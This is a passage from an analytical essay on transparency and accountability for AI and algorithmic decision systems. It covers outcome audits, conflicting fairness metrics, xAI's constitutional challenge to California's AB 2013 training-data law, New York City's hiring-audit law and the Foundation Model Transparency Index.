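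A forum that relies on testing therefore needs to know that the system exists, what it is for and who runs it. It needs enough access to run many tests, and some assurance that the system behaves the same way for testers as for other users. It also needs a standard for judging the results. Most of this is far less sensitive than a model's weights, but an organisation that uses its system only internally could withhold all of it.

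Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that checking a model's outcomes is indispensable because bias often originates outside the code. An employer might train a hiring model on performance reviews by prejudiced supervisors, or on the records of women whose work suffered because colleagues harassed them. Even if the programmers did everything right and the employer could prove that it applied the model identically to every applicant, the model would still disadvantage women. Only the actual outcomes would reveal this. Kim accepts that an audit of outcomes cannot pinpoint the cause, but she thinks it is essential for discovering the problem. A forum concerned with discrimination therefore needs both a proof about the process and a test of its results, because they establish different things.

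Kroll and colleagues also worried that American law might prevent companies from acting on what an audit found. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kim replies that New Haven disappointed particular people who had prepared for the exam, whereas an employer that changes its model for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. After *Ricci*, a federal appeals court let Buffalo replace a police promotion exam partly to avoid lawsuits by minority officers, which supports her reading.

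Kim has since widened her proposals, arguing that anti-discrimination law needs the support of broader systems for overseeing algorithms. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises her article.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

Kim describes auditing as a way to promote transparency, whereas Kroll and colleagues discuss it as something "beyond transparency". They differ partly because they use "transparency" to mean different things, as do people in the wider argument about whether disclosure is necessary.

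If transparency means publication to everyone, accountability is possible without it. A court could examine a secret tax-audit rule in a closed hearing and cancel an audit that broke the rule. A regulator could also hold a lender to account by testing it with invented loan applications.

If transparency means that some forum gets reliable information about what the actor did, it is necessary for accountability almost by definition, because informing the forum is the first stage of giving an account. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly includes traceable records among the requirements of accountability. The information need not come from the developer, but without it the forum would have to guess what the actor did.

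Kroll and colleagues do not dispute this second claim. They call it socially unacceptable to disclose nothing about the basis for a decision, and suggest that lawmakers could make companies that do not use the technical tools reveal their code and inputs, at least to courts. Using those tools also discloses something, since a published proof shows that a certain statement is true. In a piece for the LSE Media Policy Project, Kroll writes that systems can be "transparent about the properties that matter" while their owners keep data and trade secrets private.

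*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) develops the second meaning. It defines a system as transparent to people in a particular role to the extent that its structure lets them get answers to the questions they legitimately have. In a recruitment system, an auditor might be able to learn whether all candidates were treated equally, while a rejected candidate could not learn why she failed. The definition covers only whether an answer exists and whether the person's role gives access to it, so a system can count as transparent to someone who does not understand the answer.

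A more contentious claim, between the two meanings, is that the forum needs the developer's own underlying material, such as the model and its training data. Busuioc and colleagues accept this, and Kroll and colleagues deny that it is generally true. Neither side is right about every question a forum might ask. Proofs and outside tests can establish what the lender's model does, but not why the lender included postcodes. A regulator could learn that only from the lender's records or staff. Kroll later moves in this direction in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), which calls for evidence of how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked.

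### Who chooses the rule, and who checks the forum

People who agree on all this could still disagree about who should choose the rule that the developer proves it followed. Congress chose the rule for the visa lottery, while lenders mostly choose their own rules for loans, within the limits of discrimination law. Kroll and colleagues warn that when a law is vague, programmers fill in the details, although they may know little about the policy and voters cannot remove them. Kroll and colleagues also suggest that legislators specify the properties a program must have and consider requiring a statement of its purpose.

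The choice matters because reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Kim points out that some common definitions are incompatible when the groups differ in how often the predicted event happens. Suppose that 100 people apply for loans from each side of the city, and that 20 of the western applicants and 40 of the eastern ones would default. The lender's model catches three quarters of the future defaulters on each side and wrongly refuses a quarter of those who would repay:

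| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, and refused | 15 of 20 | 30 of 40 |
| Would repay, but refused | 20 of 80 | 15 of 60 |
| Total refused | 35 | 45 |
| Share of those refused who would have repaid | 57% | 33% |

The lender could prove that its model makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate in the east and west of the city. Someone in the west could reply that most of the people refused there would have repaid, compared with a third of those refused in the east. Unless the model's predictions were perfect, the lender could not equalise both the error rates and these shares. Proving that the model meets one standard would not justify the lender's choice of that standard.

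People may also disagree about whether to use the system at all. Kalbag, in *Algorithms alone can’t meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable*, quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who thinks the dispute is ultimately about whom algorithmic processes should be accountable to. He suggests that engineers will usually respond to bias by collecting more data, while the public may have broader concerns. Real Life's *Odd Numbers* gives the example of Alondra Nelson, president of the Social Science Research Council, who struggled to see why anyone would want facial recognition to work better on Black people when it is disproportionately used to surveil them. Proving that the software was equally accurate for everyone would not address her objection.

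The other disagreement is about whether the public must be able to check the forum. A court or regulator that inspects a system in private may be careless, or too close to the company. Kroll concedes that showing material only to a trusted overseer may not convince sceptics, which is one of the better arguments for publishing proofs. According to Kroll and colleagues, many American jurisdictions require certified software on voting machines, but officials have often run uncertified updates. With published commitments, outsiders could check that the approved version was in use, though they would still have to trust whoever approved it.

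Some writers want more than that for governments' own systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that democratic control requires at least a baseline of public information, particularly now that governments buy so many systems from private suppliers. R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* proposes that courts use only sentencing software whose code, weights and anonymised training data are public. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* discusses a prisoner named Rodríguez, who was denied parole on the basis of an erroneous score. Procedural regularity is little help against a mistake in the inputs, because a program can apply the right rule to the wrong facts. The prisoner is often the person best placed to notice such a mistake, if he can see what the program recorded about him.

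Kroll and colleagues answer that the legal system already works with partial information. Courts exclude hearsay and illegally obtained evidence, and they seal juvenile records. This is a fair reply to demands for full disclosure, but it does not settle what the public should know about the rules themselves. If a judge excludes a defendant's evidence as hearsay, the defendant can look up the hearsay rule and appeal. A taxpayer selected for audit under a secret rule can verify that the authority followed it, but she has to rely on someone else's judgement that the rule is fair.

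## The view that some secrecy deserves protection

Most people who defend secrecy in AI accept that outsiders need some information, but think that beyond a certain point the harm from disclosure outweighs the benefit of more scrutiny. Companies may stop investing in methods that rivals can copy. People may cheat a system once they know its rules, as taxpayers might if the tax authority published its secret audit rule. Attackers may find the system's weak points, and published data may expose the people whose records it contains.

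### Secrecy as a reward for investment

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, makes the economic argument in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a filing in its lawsuit against California's law on training data. It argues that a model is only as good as the data it is trained on. Developers therefore spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources their competitors aren't using, because unique data can let a model respond in ways that other models can't. If a law makes a developer name its sources, xAI says, competitors benefit from the search without paying for it, and the developer has less reason to search next time.

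The argument for keeping a data source secret is most persuasive when finding the source was the hard part. It is weaker when the developer holds an exclusive licence to an archive, since naming the archive would not let anyone else use it. It is weaker still for public web pages, which developers generally collect anyway.

Secrecy can also hold innovation back. As *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* points out, a competitor who learns how a system works may free-ride on it, but may also build something better. The article warns that companies sometimes claim secrecy strategically, and quotes Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal on companies learning that the label "trade secret" can stall requests for information that is merely embarrassing. So the economic argument does not show that any particular secret deserves protection, and the company still has to explain what it would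 lose by disclosing it.

### Rules that people can game

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* defines gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour by loan applicants, job candidates and others that harms society by getting them good outcomes they should not have had. Clearing an overdraft to raise a credit score does not count as gaming, nor does getting round an unjustified refusal.

Suppose applicants learn that the lender marks down eastern postcodes, and some start giving a relative's address in the west. Those who would have defaulted are gaming the score, but some would have repaid and are only avoiding a mistakenly low score. Gaming wastes the applicants' effort and makes the postcode less informative, so the lender must either check addresses or make worse decisions. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this, but it would also stop good borrowers in the east from learning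 why the lender refused them, and hide the choice to use postcodes from anyone who might object to it.

According to the article, opacity can help when people could realistically game a system or when rivals could copy a genuine trade secret, but it does harm when it conceals bias, inefficiency or design choices that suit the decision-maker better than the public. Outsiders usually can't tell whether opacity is helping or doing harm. The article therefore proposes starting with the pattern of a system's errors, which an organisation can publish without revealing how to game it. Strong disparities between social groups or a lopsided mix of errors would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could rebut by explaining the pattern.

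The lender might, for example, refuse 300 people who would have repaid, while lending to only ten who default. That may be good business, since the lender loses more on a default than it would have earned in interest on a loan it refused. But its accounts don't show the harm to the people it refused, so a regulator would have reason to ask whether the lender set its threshold too high.

The proposal is also hard to carry out in lending. A lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid, so it cannot simply count its wrongful refusals. It would have to approve some doubtful applicants as an experiment or get records from other lenders. Mistakes are easier to count when the outcome becomes known whatever the system decides, as with a forecast of which patients will fall ill.

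The article concludes that much less secrecy is justified than people commonly assume, and that regulators can usually require disclosure of key design parameters and training data characteristics even where the risks are real. It also cites work by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues suggesting that openness may make a system's predictions more accurate even when the system is easy to game.

### Attackers and people in the records

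The security argument resembles the one about gaming. An attacker who knows which examples a malware detector learned from can look for kinds of malware missing from those examples. California accepted a version of this argument in its training-data law, which exempts systems used only for security and integrity. The law also exempts systems used only to operate aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies, but it does not exempt ordinary chatbots.

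Secrecy can also make people less safe. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), says that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer discloses something about the data. A general statement would help attackers little, though a list of the removed documents might help them a great deal.

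Privacy is a better reason for withholding raw data. Conversations with a chatbot may reveal illnesses or affairs, and a developer that trained on them could not publish them without exposing its users. But a developer can disclose facts about its data without publishing the records. California asks developers only to say whether their datasets include personal information, which the people in those datasets might well want to know.

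### xAI's lawsuit against California

The leading court test of these arguments is *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company claimed that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague to obey. The day after suing, it published a limited disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it maintained that full compliance would reveal them.

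The law took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend enforcement while the case continued. Courts grant one only if the challenger shows, among other things, that it will probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal heard argument on 23 February and refused the injunction on 4 March.

He did reject California's argument that xAI lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The company had complied only partly and plainly did not want to disclose more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

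The refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He had little evidence, and he left open a different result on each claim.

### Whether the law takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI's stronger claim is that forced publication is itself a taking, like seizing land, so California owes compensation whatever its reasons. Under its weaker claim, a court would weigh how far the law upsets the expectations a company reasonably relied on when it invested.

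Either way, xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains why the judge thought it had not. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences matter commercially. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Bernal, requires a company to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

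Some reluctance to give details is understandable because inspecting a secret may destroy it (Katyal's paradox), but xAI could ask the court to seal those details. This part of the ruling depends on what xAI chose to plead, so a more specific filing could change the outcome.

xAI's rivals have also weakened its claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries under the same law without suing. If the attorney general treats those fairly general documents as adequate, xAI will probably have to show why its own summary would give away more than theirs. The rivals' summaries do not prove xAI wrong, because its data may be more distinctive. They do suggest that the claim turns on how much detail California wants, and when Sokhansanj wrote, in January 2026, the attorney general had issued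 no guidance about that.

The timing of the law favours xAI. According to Sokhansanj, a taking depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but the governor signed it only in September 2024. A developer that chose its data in 2023, the year xAI was founded, could not have known that California would ask about it. California's SB 53, another AI disclosure law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and including a similar provision in AB 2013 would have removed much of the problem.

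### Whether the law compels speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. xAI developed this argument most fully in a brief to the Supreme Court in a related case, three weeks after losing before Judge Bernal. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) calls the company's training process "the secret sauce that gives xAI's models a competitive edge" and claims a constitutional right not to talk about it. xAI adds that consumers would also like to know why Rolex prices its watches as it does and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. If a state can compel speech whenever buyers would find the information useful, xAI argues, there is no limit to what the state can demand.

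American courts judge such laws by one of three tests, and much of the case is about which one applies:

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early record |
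| The *Zauderer* test | The information is factual and uncontroversial, and requiring it is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California |

Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, which would normally call for strict scrutiny. But courts are more lenient about commercial speech. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report how they set prices, and in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) the Ninth Circuit treated those reports as commercial speech. The judge concluded that the disclosures AB 2013 requires are probably commercial speech too, because they help people choose among AI products.

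xAI also argued that California was trying to influence what models say by singling out supposedly biased data. The judge replied that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from the statute or any legislator.

xAI also argued that consumers care about how a model performs, and that only competitors would benefit from technical details about its data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's answer. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about datasets, and gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he acknowledged that further litigation might show that the summaries are of little use, or that California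 asks for more than it needs. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but that this was not enough.

Performance is also hard to judge without knowing something about the training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a later brief in which CAIDP, another AI association and several researchers list benchmark contamination among the things that undisclosed data can conceal. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If a model has trained on the test questions, its score overstates its ability and would mislead a customer comparing scores. However, a high-level summary of the data might be too general to reveal contamination.

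### Whether the law is too vague

A law can also be unconstitutional if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of twelve topics is open-ended, so a developer never knows when it has said enough. A cautious company would then disclose too much.

Judge Bernal granted that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but pointed to the precise list that follows it. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. xAI questioned whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, but had not alleged that it had any such systems. Deciding whether "training" data differs from "development" data would need more evidence about what legislators intended and how the industry uses the words.

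This was probably the weakest of the three claims as xAI presented it, though the complaint about detail is reasonable. California could settle much of that complaint by saying whether xAI's December disclosure is adequate. If it is, the company also has little reason to fear for its secrets.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 17 March, in case No. 26-1591, and Judge Bernal later paused the proceedings in his own court. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the company's opening brief, filed in May. xAI argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself considered insufficient, and that he had relied on speculation that the state might later prove something better. The criticism has some force, because the intermediate test requires the state to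 justify its law.

California replied in July that AB 2013 gives consumers facts that help them choose a model. The state called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit organisation joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to the ingredient labels on food. Its brief argues that AB 2013 requires facts, which xAI can put in its own words, whereas an earlier California law that the Ninth Circuit found objectionable would have pushed social media companies into giving opinions on controversial content. In response to xAI's point that it has no economic motive to make these disclosures, the brief argues that drug companies have no economic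 motive to publicise dangerous interactions either, which is why the law makes them do so.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when arguing that the data was secret. The comparison supports disclosure in that a food label lists ingredients without giving the method, so a manufacturer can obey the law and keep its recipe. But it also supports secrecy, because with training data the name of an ingredient may be the valuable part. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), xAI argued in its September reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

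The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that defends the law on broader grounds. The brief argues that people need information about AI systems as citizens as well as consumers, and that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

xAI had made the opposing case in its own friend-of-the-court brief, the one it filed at the Supreme Court. There it supports the drug manufacturers, who want the Court to overturn *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Besides the speech ruling, it attacks the Ninth Circuit's view that the manufacturers could not reasonably expect to keep their secrets because they work in a "highly regulated" industry. xAI warns that the same reasoning would let states demand its training data, or Coca-Cola's formula. The reasoning might not stretch that far, since in 2023 AI companies faced far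 less regulation than drug manufacturers.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, much the same question xAI raised with its Rolex example. California argues that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. That may be a good defence of this statute, but it leaves open what a future one could require. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

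The court is deciding only whether xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) should get temporary relief, but its choice of test could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and perhaps nearly any disclosure law. A ruling on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue than *Zauderer* does.

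The Supreme Court may intervene first. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, reports that on 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's views on *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75 per cent of the cases in which it makes such a request. If it took the case and overturned the Ninth Circuit's decision, Judge Bernal's treatment of AB 2013 as commercial speech would lose its main precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argue that two older Ninth Circuit decisions would support the law anyway. AB 2013 remains in force, so developers still have to publish their summaries.

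## Whether required disclosure changes what companies do

Laws like California's rest on the expectation that companies will behave better once they have to publish. The most ambitious version of this idea needs hardly any regulators. The government only orders companies to publish certain facts. Buyers then punish poor performers by going elsewhere, investors by selling their shares, and reporters by writing about whichever company comes last.

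One advantage of requiring disclosure is that officials don't have to decide how much bias or risk is too much, which is often the hardest thing for legislators to agree on. A company may also improve before anyone reads its disclosure, because its managers have to collect figures they had never looked at and know that a rival's will appear beside them. Governments also have long experience with disclosure laws. Meehan lists securities, hazardous chemicals, car safety and food among the fields that already have them. At the Senate hearing she describes, Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted scorecards and "nutrition labels" for AI, to make companies compete on safety and trustworthiness.

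Even when disclosure is required, it works only if the information is accurate, the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman describe reads it and acts on it, and the company responds by changing its conduct as well as its paperwork.

### Evidence from other fields

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Fung, Graham and Weil found that public disclosures are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. In their account, disclosure succeeds when the information changes what consumers do, which then leads companies to change in the way the policy intended. These 18 cases show how disclosure can go wrong, but they aren't enough to estimate how often disclosure laws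 fail in general.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, arguing in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that most people find the large amount of required information neither comprehensible nor useful. American home loans are a common example. A borrower may face 50 different disclosure forms, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the forms do not curb predatory lending. This is a strong argument against disclosures that each customer must read alone, but it is weaker where a journalist or researcher can read the document and tell others what it says. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for such intermediaries.

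Nutrition labels, Blumenthal's model for AI, have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. They became widespread in the United States after 1973, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard format. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that the labels on 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

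The vitamin figure does not measure how inaccurate the labels were, or whether shoppers chose worse food because of them. Injunctions are only one of an agency's tools. Still, the FDA employs many scientists, and a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a jar without the manufacturer's help. If labels were so often wrong under those conditions, a government should not assume that AI developers' statements will be accurate when few officials can check them.

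Private lawsuits do not fill the gap either. American consumers have no federal right to sue over a misleading food label, though competitors do. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for marketing a drink as pomegranate juice, while a federal agency was investigating POM's own claims that pomegranates prevent disease. Competitors have a motive to check each other's claims, but they are unlikely to complain about something they all do.

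Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure rule in unwanted ways. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, which can cause severe allergic reactions, more products began to list it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues explain that a manufacturer is less likely to face a penalty for declaring sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out. People with the allergy therefore have fewer foods they can safely buy. A developer could respond similarly to an AI disclosure law by declaring that its data "may include" every sensitive category.

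### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the closest AI has come to a test of disclosure alone. The law covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also make information about the audit public and notify candidates.

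An auditor calculates how often the tool advances people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get its impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

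Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that number, although other discrimination laws would still apply. To get employers to fix biased tools, the city relied on job seekers, who could avoid those employers, and on employers' fear of discrimination claims.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the information. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The students often ran out of time. On average, they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice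 and 19 looking for an audit.

Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool largely decides the outcome, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer may have published nothing because it uses no such tool, because it thinks its tool is exempt, or because it is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

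The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. But a notice sent after someone applies comes too late to help them decide whether to apply.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit before the students began searching. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in the city.

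Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 over a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit gives a plaintiff some of the evidence. So the employers with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them, and the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

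Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024, and found only 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report finds that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but that software may not include a tool that the law covers, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the record needed to see whether a tool had improved.

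Many reports also lacked information about applicants' sex or race. Suppose, for example, that a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. The ratio falls to 0.74 if all 40 are women (52 of 140 women advanced) and rises to 0.98 if all 40 are men. A reader of the published figure cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they allowed for missing data, tools whose published results met the four-fifths rule could often be violating it.

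The State Comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The DCWP relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, in which the DCWP had found only one. The DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

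New York's law provides little evidence about what published information can do, because so many employers ignored it that job seekers had almost nothing to react to. But disclosure alone was attractive mainly because it seemed to need few officials, and New York needed officials just to get the information published and more of them to notice when it was incomplete.

The law changed some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One respondent to Wright and colleagues' survey said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether applicants gained from this. No law makes employers publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters, so an applicant rejected by a person instead of a program has even less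 data to compare.

Enforcement may be about to improve. The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who had been commissioner for ten months by November 2026. It also reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If the DCWP starts fining employers that publish nothing, researchers will be able to study what job seekers and employers do with a reasonably full set of audits.

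### Naming and ranking companies

Publicity has a better record when outsiders do the measuring. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, is an early study of what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose facial-analysis programs made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the named companies had reduced their errors and outperformed two companies that the first test had not covered.

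This study compared the same companies on the same measure before and after publicity, which is the kind of evidence New York's law failed to produce. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the named companies may have differed from the others in resources or in how much they were already working on the problem. It also concerns a defect that engineers could fix. The researchers could test the products without the companies disclosing their data or models, so the study supports the case for publicity but does not show that compulsory disclosure would have had the same effect.

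The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, puts similar pressure on companies to be more open. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other products are built. The index checks 100 items of information and gives a developer one point for each item it discloses adequately. Companies take part voluntarily, so the index tests whether embarrassment over a low score is enough to make them more open.

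| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports prepared by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, researchers' searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came partly from the new method, which let companies volunteer information that the researchers had been unable to find. But volunteering it was also a change in behaviour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Several set up internal procedures for answering the questions. No one required this, and it is probably the best evidence in AI that a public ranking can get companies to disclose more.

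The improvement in scores did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, the French developer Mistral lost 37 points, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six.

A falling score doesn't by itself prove that companies have become more secretive, because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025. The new questions cover topics such as a developer's five largest sources of licensed data and how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model. No company answered the question about overlap adequately. Harder questions lower scores even if companies disclose as much as before. The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the index, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each.

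New entrants cannot explain why Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell, however. Mistral's score may have dropped partly because it did not prepare a report in 2025, as companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, but Meta did prepare one and still lost half its points. The clearest evidence of a retreat is that some companies stopped disclosing specific items they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. It did not do so in 2025, although its total score that year was 66, up from 25 in 2023.

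Developers consistently disclosed little about some subjects. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they earned on average 20 per cent of the available points for data and 17 per cent for computing power, compared with 62 per cent for their models' capabilities. Two years later, Wan and colleagues again found training data and computing power among the most opaque subjects, along with how people use the models and what effects the models have. Companies seem willing to publish information that advertises their products, but public ranking has barely changed what they disclose about the rest.

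Even a perfect score would not show that a developer behaves well. The 2025 index gives a point for disclosing how much water a developer used to train its model, regardless of the amount. If a company's score falls, outsiders have less information with which to judge whether it has become more careless about safety or bias, but the lower score does not mean that it has.

### What the successes have in common

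Where publicity worked, people could compare companies on the same measure. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test on each company's product, and the transparency index used the same questions for every developer. New York's audits varied so much in format and had so many gaps that researchers needed custom software and a lot of manual work to put them in one table. A common form and a public collection would have fixed much of that cheaply, though applicant data would still have been missing.

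Disclosure is also more likely to change what companies do if its audience can use the information and has an alternative. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions than the public does, and can require disclosure in a contract. This fits the theory that buyers can discipline sellers, though these companies may also have less to lose by being open. Job seekers are in a much weaker position, because few people will turn down an interview over an impact ratio. If every good model comes from similar data gathered in similar ways, consumers have no better one to choose, however much companies disclose.

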